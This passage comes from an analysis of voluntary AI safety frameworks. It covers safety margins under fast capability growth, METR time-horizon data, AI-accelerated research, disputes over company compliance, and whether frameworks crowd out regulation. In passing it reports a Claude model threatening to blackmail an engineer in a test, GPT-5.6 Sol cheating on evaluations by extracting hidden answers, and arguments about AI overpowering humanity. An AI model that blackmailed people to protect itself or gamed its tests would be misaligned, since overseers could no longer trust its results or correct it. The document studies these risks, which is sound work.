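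Amodei (2026) described a similar limit from the companies' side. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he wrote that he and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, which "are not enough", because these measures had felt like all that was possible. If so, the political climate limited the law more than any shortage of good models did.

Accidents had little to do with the laws of 2025. The California committee illustrated the danger mostly with experiments, such as a test in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer. The summer's break-ins didn't produce the FRONTIER Act either, since its sponsors had circulated a draft in June. But the break-ins seem to have changed what people consider adequate. Hashim criticized Anthropic's October draft partly because it would require less than a bill written before the public had become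 so worried. In Europe the connection is direct, because the planned investigations concern the incidents.

Elections may matter more to AI law from now on. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled under a Republican Congress and President Trump, who dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, after midterms in which voters signaled they were "unhappy about AI". Democratic leaders have called for a bill, though Trump could still veto it.

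## Why the step-by-step approach depends on gradual AI progress

Companies, testers and legislators all need time to turn a warning into a safeguard, and models keep improving while they work. The incrementalist defense therefore depends on gradual progress in AI. But people use "gradual" for at least four assumptions, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest:

1. Capabilities grow without large jumps.
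2. They grow slowly compared with the time institutions need to respond.
3. Tests reveal the growth.
4. Warning signs appear before irreversible harm.

Even smooth progress can be too fast for the step-by-step approach. Karnofsky took about a year to rewrite Anthropic's policy. If the longest software task that AI models could handle doubled steadily every 3.6 months, it would grow over such a year from, say, 12 hours to about 120 hours, or three working weeks.

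Tests can also miss smooth, slow growth. Once models passed most of Anthropic's quick biology tests, further improvement barely showed in the scores. Even a company with excellent tests might get no warning that convinces people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event short of AGI itself would make everyone agree that it was time to act.

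Whether progress looks gradual also depends on what one measures. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Raising a model's reliability on each step from 80% to 95% looks like steady progress, but it increases the chance of completing the attack from about 11% to about 60%.

### How large the safety margin has to be

A company that wants to act before a model is dangerous needs an easier test that gives a warning first. The margin, B, is the distance between the warning level and the dangerous level, measured in doublings of the relevant ability.

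In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level and the company carries on. It tests again t months later. It then takes d months to decide that the result is real and L months to build the safeguards. Capability grows by g doublings a month throughout. It may also jump by an extra J, perhaps because a new training method works unusually well, and the test may understate the model's ability by e. The safeguards arrive in time only if

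B ≥ g(t + d + L) + J + e

Take three months between tests, one month to decide and twelve to build, or 16 months in total. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Growth per month | Margin needed before J and e | Margin with one doubling each for J and e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 4 doublings (16-fold) | 6 doublings (64-fold) |
| 0.5 doublings | 8 doublings (256-fold) | 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |

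Doubling the pace of progress squares the margin, before accounting for J and e. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a working month. With a 16-fold margin, the warning has to come when the model can do 10-hour tasks. If the pace doubles, the margin becomes 256-fold and the warning has to come at 38-minute tasks, when the model is still so far from dangerous that few people would take the warning seriously.

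The company has to plan for the future rate of growth. If growth runs at 0.25 doublings a month for four months and then at 0.5 for the next twelve, the company needs to allow for 7 doublings, or 128-fold growth. If it projected last year's pace of 0.25, it would allow for only 16-fold growth, an eighth of what it needs.

Anthropic's old promise to pause replaced much of the margin it would otherwise have needed. If a company stops improving its model as soon as the warning comes, capability doesn't grow while the company decides and builds, so the margin only has to cover gt + J + e. In the slower example, gt is 0.75 doublings, a factor of about 1.7. Without the pause, the company needs the full 16-fold margin. But one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals from improving their models, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise.

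### The buffer in Anthropic's early policy

Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. It also set the warning level a sixfold rise in effective compute below the dangerous level, as a buffer. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the numerical buffer.

Suppose effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. A sixfold buffer then leaves this much time to decide and build:

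| Yearly growth | Time until growth uses up the buffer | Left after three months between tests | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None |

At the faster pace, the rule about fourfold rises would have triggered a test after 3.8 months, leaving about one month.

Building the safeguards took longer than that. Anthropic wrote on October 15, 2024, that its teams were already developing the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, and it activated them on May 22, 2025, just over seven months later. So even at the slower pace, with tests every three months, a company that started only after the warning would probably have been late.

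Anthropic also couldn't be sure that its buffer was sixfold, because its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer that size. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This was a source of error, although Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

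In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to get a warning at least one full test interval before a model became dangerous. A warning exactly one interval ahead would cover only the progress expected between tests (gt), leaving no margin for deciding how to respond, building safeguards, sudden jumps in capability, or errors.

### Arguments about continuity

Christiano made the best-known case for continuous AI progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that many well-funded groups are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Change could still be very rapid, and he thought a "slow" takeoff would bring large economic effects sooner than a sudden one.

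Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a large gain could go unused until a fairly small change released it. AI companies are looking for such gains and will usually take them in smaller steps as they become available. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but it assumes the companies search well. If they have all overlooked an important method, the first one to find it may get several years' worth of improvement at once.

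In 2022, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described a different kind of break, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI's abilities might at some point carry over to many new fields, but the training that had made it behave well would not. Years of reassuring tests would then be poor evidence about the next model. A defender can reply that weaker models should show small versions of this failure first, and the break-ins of 2026 may be examples, since they exposed serious misbehavior while the damage was still limited.

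Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the hardest part is the gap between AI that could not overpower humanity and AI that could. Engineers can learn from failures before that point, but a failure afterwards may leave no chance to try again. This argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps in capability, because even under smooth progress some model would be the first that could overpower humanity. One reply is that under continuous progress, the last harmless model closely resembles the first dangerous one, so most of what people learned from it should still apply. The disagreement depends on whether a model would behave differently because it could now overpower humanity. If it would, two models with nearly the same test scores could pose very different risks.

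In October 2023, Christiano put the chance at well over 90% that Anthropic's proposed ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. His estimate supports the fourth assumption for that threshold, but it leaves open whether the safeguards would be ready.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, but one event can't settle their disagreement about how AI develops when his probability was only about twice Christiano's.

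### How fast and how smoothly capabilities have grown

The most familiar measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

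When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it noted that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It added longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the newest models can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A response that takes 16 months would have needed a margin of about 5-fold at the old rate and needs about 22-fold at the new one. Growth has stayed close to exponential in each period, which supports the first assumption, but the faster doubling undermines the second.

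Even specialists who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. The November figure of one working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of that range. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months before. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

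The estimates have also become much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and by May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) ran into a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained an answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. The highest and lowest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart, which is more than the whole margin in the slower example. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly because of the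 long-term trend. METR therefore filled a gap in its tests by assuming that progress had stayed gradual, which is reasonable in ordinary times but would be wrong if a model had jumped ahead.

Reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings are also not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that wants to express its margin in doublings needs a scale on which each doubling is about the same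 size step.

#### Slower progress on messy work

Progress looks slower on work that a computer can't grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on the group's own work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

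*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic.

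If Naam is right, AI may need much longer to take over research, and institutions have more time than METR's trend suggests. This is less comforting for cyberattacks, because models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the result, and a program can often check whether an attack worked.

#### Jumps and changes of slope

The best evidence of a jump also comes from cybersecurity. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, while its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. A jump that size has the same effect as adding seven months to the company's response time. In the slower example, the response time would rise from 16 months to 23, and the margin from 16-fold to about 54-fold.

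A trend can also change slope without a jump. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published on how well 13 models predicted text from the company's own codebase. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nobody can convert that directly into a measure of danger, since one company's code is a narrow test, but it is a reason not to estimate g from a long average.

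### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If models speed up AI research, g rises with capabilities, and a fixed margin protects a company for less and less time. The best public evidence comes from the study METR staff carried out inside Anthropic between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

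The figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected anything so large.

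Other evidence conflicts with this or complicates it:

- Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.
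- In a pilot by METR researchers, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 users' final result after about 4.4 hours, as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes. The newer model clearly helped more, but this was one task with an easily measured goal.
- Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this would cut AI's share of the acceleration to below half.
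- Part of the rise may be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and thought it fitted a jump at Mythos followed by growth about 1.63 times as steep as before.

A company setting a margin for next year can leave the cause of faster growth partly unsettled, because the growth uses up the margin whether it comes from AI or from more chips. The cause matters more after that, because a single jump uses up part of the margin once, whereas a lasting rise in g takes away more time every month.

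Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the pace of AI progress might keep rising. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, so in her simple model labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. If AI already helps that much, she argues, better models could soon help far more. But her estimate depends heavily on how well labor can substitute for experiments, and she calls it very uncertain.

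Anthropic's threshold shows how long it can take to decide whether a warning is real. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

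METR published that review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. If effective compute was growing 81-fold a year, it rose about fourfold over that time. The worked example's one-month allowance for a decision looks optimistic.

### Building the safeguards before the warning

A company can shrink the margin it needs by having the safeguards ready before the warning comes. In the worked example, this cuts the response time from 16 months to four. The margin before J and e then falls from 16-fold to 2-fold at the slower pace, and from 256-fold to 4-fold at the faster one.

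Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in advance. Its October 2024 plan described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that act during a conversation, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company therefore had the protections ready for Opus 4. Preparing early is probably the best practical response to fast progress for any safeguard that people know how to build.

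Preparing safeguards early has drawbacks, though. Staff have to do the work before any test has shown it is needed, when product teams have good reason to want the same engineers. The company may also prepare for the wrong danger. If it turns the safeguards on early as a precaution, customers have to bear the extra computation and refused requests sooner. Anthropic has not published how much its preparation cost, so outsiders can't tell how easily other companies could do the same.

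Preparing early also requires a forecast of when the warning will come. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build, and a company expects its warning in 18 months because capability has been doubling every seven months. It starts work in month 6, planning to finish just in time. If capability actually doubles every 3.6 months, the warning comes after about nine months, and the company finishes the safeguards nearly nine months after that.

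For the most serious dangers, a company may not know of any safeguard it could build in advance. Nobody has a proven way to keep control of an AI much more capable than people, so L is the time the research would take, which is unknown, and no company can calculate a margin from it. If the warning came before the research was finished, the company would have to stop. Protecting against its rivals' models would require a law or binding agreement that slowed everyone down.

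## Safety-washing and false reassurance

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safer than it is to gain trust or avoid constraint, so a critic who alleges it needs evidence about the company's purpose. People are falsely reassured when they believe risk is better managed than it is, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. A critic who makes this charge needs evidence about what somebody believed.

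Safety-washing and false reassurance can each happen without the other. Suppose a safety team writes a framework in good faith, convinced that its tests would catch a model able to help build a pathogen. If legislators read it and relax, but the tests miss that ability, the team has falsely reassured them without safety-washing. Another company might attempt safety-washing by posting a vague framework the night before a summit, purely to avoid criticism, but reassure nobody because every reporter dismisses it as empty.

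METR's 2023 text and several company policies openly stated that they were inadequate. A company that admits a gap isn't hiding it, so the charge of safety-washing fails on that point. But people who hear only that the company has a framework may still be reassured. Some who read the admission may even trust the company more, assuming that a company so frank has the problem under control.

Researchers also use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as advances in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, which makes this possible.

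Critics adapted the term "safety-washing" from "greenwashing", and some people doubt that the comparison works. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about how to make AI safe, so "safety-washing" can become an insult for any approach the speaker dislikes. Comparing a company's actions with its own promises avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't require agreement on the best approach.

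### What critics have to show

The charge that frameworks do harm by reassuring people has three premises:

1. The text, or the way a company presents it, suggests more protection than exists.
2. An audience believes it.
3. The belief changes what that audience does.

To support the first premise, critics must compare what companies promised with what they did. The second requires evidence of what people thought at the time, preferably recorded before they had any reason to feel betrayed. The third is the hardest to support because it requires some idea of what those people would have done if they had thought the protection was weaker.

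All three must also hold for the same audience. If engineers trusted a framework but legislators ignored it, the engineers' trust can't explain a weak law.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It covers all sixteen companies that signed the commitments, the first of them in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

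The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, got 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points.)

These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company might protect its weights well and not disclose how, for good security reasons. But some scoring choices favor the companies. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no products that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents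 the detection of abuse material.

So the average means that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke 47% of their promises.

According to Wang and colleagues, six of the first seven signatories told MIT Technology Review in a 2024 survey what they had done. The magazine found progress on testing models for weaknesses and on watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Anthropic (2025) describes on its Transparency Hub how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers both finished and unfinished work.

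The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. Companies had until February 10, 2025 to publish their frameworks. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. These grades are one organization's judgment. The Midas Project also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

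A company can also remove the promises people remember from its framework and then keep all the ones that remain. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. Mistral, which received a failing grade, replied that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

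### Disputes over particular models

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several alleged breaches, drawing on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

| Company and date | Rule in its framework | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The rule did not apply to a coding model |
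| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability | GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without those safeguards | The rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
| Google, February 2026 | New tests after a material rise in performance | An updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | Tests of the older model applied; Google later said it had run more |

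xAI was also late. It met the Seoul deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and published a fuller version six months later.

The OpenAI case is the most useful for judging the first premise because it concerns the company's own wording. In the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". It did have safeguards against cyber misuse but, as Gallagher points out, it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would probably have assumed that the model had every protection the framework called for.

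OpenAI denied breaking its rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify the intended meaning. OpenAI's internal experts had judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity.

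The company's explanation may be sincere, but it weakens the framework. If a company can settle an unclear rule in its own favor on the day of release, outsiders can't rely on their reading of any unclear rule. The question came up again after the Hugging Face break-in, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models.

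The Google case depends partly on inference. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher takes this to suggest that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, while Google cited tests of the old one. If so, customers used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google later said it had run additional tests, in which case it would have failed more in publishing than in testing.

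According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in its voluntary policy, so anyone who knew that California required companies to follow their frameworks could easily have assumed that the law covered those promises too. Gallagher sees this as an effort to minimize commitments, though it could also be ordinary legal caution.

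All of these allegations come from or rely on a watchdog that looks for violations, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because standardized external audits don't exist. Stelling and colleagues concluded that many commitments are also too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. This makes it harder to accuse companies of breaking such commitments, and it leaves the public with no good reason to feel protected by them.

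Companies have sometimes done costly work that their frameworks called for. Anthropic built classifiers against biological misuse, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that tightening security for testing and training its models had taken "substantial engineering work". The first premise is therefore well supported for some companies and particular releases, but it would be wrong to conclude that frameworks in general describe protections that don't exist.

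### What people close to Anthropic believed

The best evidence of mistaken belief is that some critics of the 2026 rewrite had understood Anthropic's policy as a firm promise to stop. At least one of them had relied on what Anthropic employees had said.

These people were unusually well informed. Many had read the policy, followed the arguments about its escape clause and could question its authors in person. If they still overestimated how binding it was, a legislator who has only an hour to study it could easily make the same mistake.

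But this evidence consists mostly of recollections that people shared after they felt let down, and people who had never believed the promise had less reason to write in. The accounts also contain few specifics, as Karnofsky noted. Dated emails or notes from 2023 to 2025 would be more convincing.

The same group provides most of the evidence for the third premise. If staff and supporters had relied heavily on the pause commitment, some of them should have left, withdrawn support or changed their plans when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. If almost nobody did, the promise probably mattered less to their decisions than they remember, although people who have spent years at a company may stay for many other reasons.

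### Officials, investors and the public

Some of the people advising governments were not falsely reassured. Yoshua Bengio, whom governments had chosen to lead an international report on AI risks, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California's legislators found in 2025 that company frameworks left gaps in what the public knew. Neither case shows what less specialized officials thought, and whether reassurance made any of them less willing to regulate is a separate question.

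After Seoul, one observer who tracked the frameworks closely complained that almost nobody paid attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies complied with them. In his plausible account, people mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and that other companies didn't. If he is right, a framework that is weak or full of caveats reassures people about as well as a strong one. This is one person's impression, but researchers could test it by asking legislative staff what a particular framework requires.

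Investors received the most explicit warnings. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

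Anthropic had a legal duty to disclose such risks, and readers can miss the important ones in a long list. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentioned the possibility of human extinction only briefly. Even so, an investor who read the filing could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to keep its technology under control. Demand for the shares doesn't show what investors believed about the danger, since someone who fully understood it might still have expected to make money.

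There is little direct evidence about what the public thinks of frameworks. By October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) was describing mounting public concern about advanced AI, so frameworks had not put everyone at ease. People might have been even more worried without them. A survey could examine this by showing one group a company's announcement of its framework and another group the same announcement with the framework's limits stated in the first paragraph, then asking both groups how well they think the company controls the risk.

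### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays press reports that the FTC opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, 2026.

On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding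 AI safety probe*).

The FTC has not said publicly that it is examining the frameworks themselves, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Politics may also have influenced the choice of targets. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and it was the only company the agency named when it confirmed the demands for testimony.

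The law's definition of deception is closer to false reassurance than to safety-washing, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. Under a standard the agency set out in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to matter to their decisions. But the standard protects consumers, so it may not help an engineer who took a job, or a legislator who dropped a bill, because of a framework.

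The documents could be more informative than the eventual ruling. Investigators could compare marketing materials with internal records of safeguards to find out whether a company advertised protections that its staff knew were missing. Such a finding would be much better evidence of safety-washing than anything now public, though it wouldn't show that customers believed the claims.

### Where companies put the caveats

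Defenders reply that the limits were public from the start, for example in METR's 2023 text and Google DeepMind's announcement of its first framework. In prepared remarks to the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Amodei told officials that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He added that Anthropic's policy was almost certainly imperfect. This is good evidence against the claim that companies hid the weaknesses of their frameworks, because he was speaking to the audience critics worried about most.

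Other caveats were much easier to miss. OpenAI put its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in the introduction to its report and the qualification on page 29. It did say in the introduction that it was being cautious because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but that caveat flattered the company. Anthropic opens the July 2026 version of its policy with recommendations for the whole industry and puts its commitments related to competitors, including its promises to delay, in an appendix. The company labels the recommendations clearly, but a hurried reader could still mistake them for its own plan.

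Governments sometimes dropped the caveats too. The White House called the 2023 commitments a "critical step toward developing responsible AI". The one-sentence introduction on the British government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the commitments as an agreement "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI" and doesn't mention that nobody can enforce them. Officials had their own reasons to present a summit as a success. A company can't control how officials describe its promises, but it can correct the description.

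The caveats also gave readers little help in judging which parts of a policy were likely to be dropped. Companies warned that the science was immature and that they would revise their policies. Those who felt betrayed in 2026 had generally accepted both points but misjudged which parts would change.

Defenders also argue that candid frameworks inform the public, and the disputes over particular models support this argument. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking its honesty rule only because xAI had published a number. A company that publishes nothing can't be caught this way, so counting alleged breaches as evidence of safety-washing risks rewarding silence. Critics have also taken some of their best material from published admissions, including much of what they say about missing safeguards for highly capable AI.

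Disclosing doubts about a promise helps most before people rely on it. If the 2023 documents had included Karnofsky's early doubts about protecting model weights alongside the requirement to do so, people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or defend its policy could have considered them.

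## Whether voluntary frameworks weaken demand for stronger measures

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to spend a year on a bill that would require companies to get a license before training very large AI models. She learns that the leading companies already test their models and have published rules about when to add safeguards. She may decide that the problem is being handled and work on housing instead. When a weak voluntary measure lowers support for a stronger compulsory one in this way, researchers call it crowding out. But she may also reason that if companies can already run the tests, a law requiring them can't be as impractical as lobbyists claim. Defenders of the frameworks are counting on this opposite effect, called crowding in.

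### How each effect would work

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, list four beliefs that a company's voluntary effort might change: how credible the company is, whether government needs to act, whether regulation is feasible, and how serious the problem is. Some of these changes could raise support for regulation and others could lower it, so they expected the overall effect to be small and to depend heavily on context.

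Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, expresses the argument that voluntary action crowds out demand for regulation as a formula, R = R(P(L), M(L)), where R is the demand for more regulation and L is how much people think companies are already doing. As L rises, people see less benefit in further government action (P falls) and a higher cost of getting more out of the industry (M rises). Both changes lower R. The formula leaves out how likely people think it is that a law could pass and work. If that were included, a rise in L could raise or lower R.

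The balance may differ from one audience to another.

| Audience | How a framework could weaken demand | How it could strengthen demand |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | They think companies are dealing with the danger | They learn that the companies themselves take it seriously |
| Legislators | They spend their limited time on industries that are doing nothing | They get a working example and expect less opposition |
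| Employees | They trust internal rules and stop pressing for outside ones | They want rivals to face the same rules |
| Campaigners | They bargain over company policies instead of laws | They can hold a company to its own words |

Voluntary measures can crowd out regulation even when no one is fooled by them. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When the regulator is present, the company regulates itself to head off a law, and the activists keep up their boycott to make a law more likely. The published version finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. That might be a fair trade in many industries, but it is a worse one in AI, where a year's delay can let models get far ahead of the rules.

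### Experiments on company pledges

The best-known evidence that voluntary programs weaken demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

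How much the companies did mattered less. A summary published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) estimates that supporters of regulation would have a 16% chance of dominating if the whole industry took shallow measures and a 4% chance if it took deep ones, a difference of only 12 points. The summary concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

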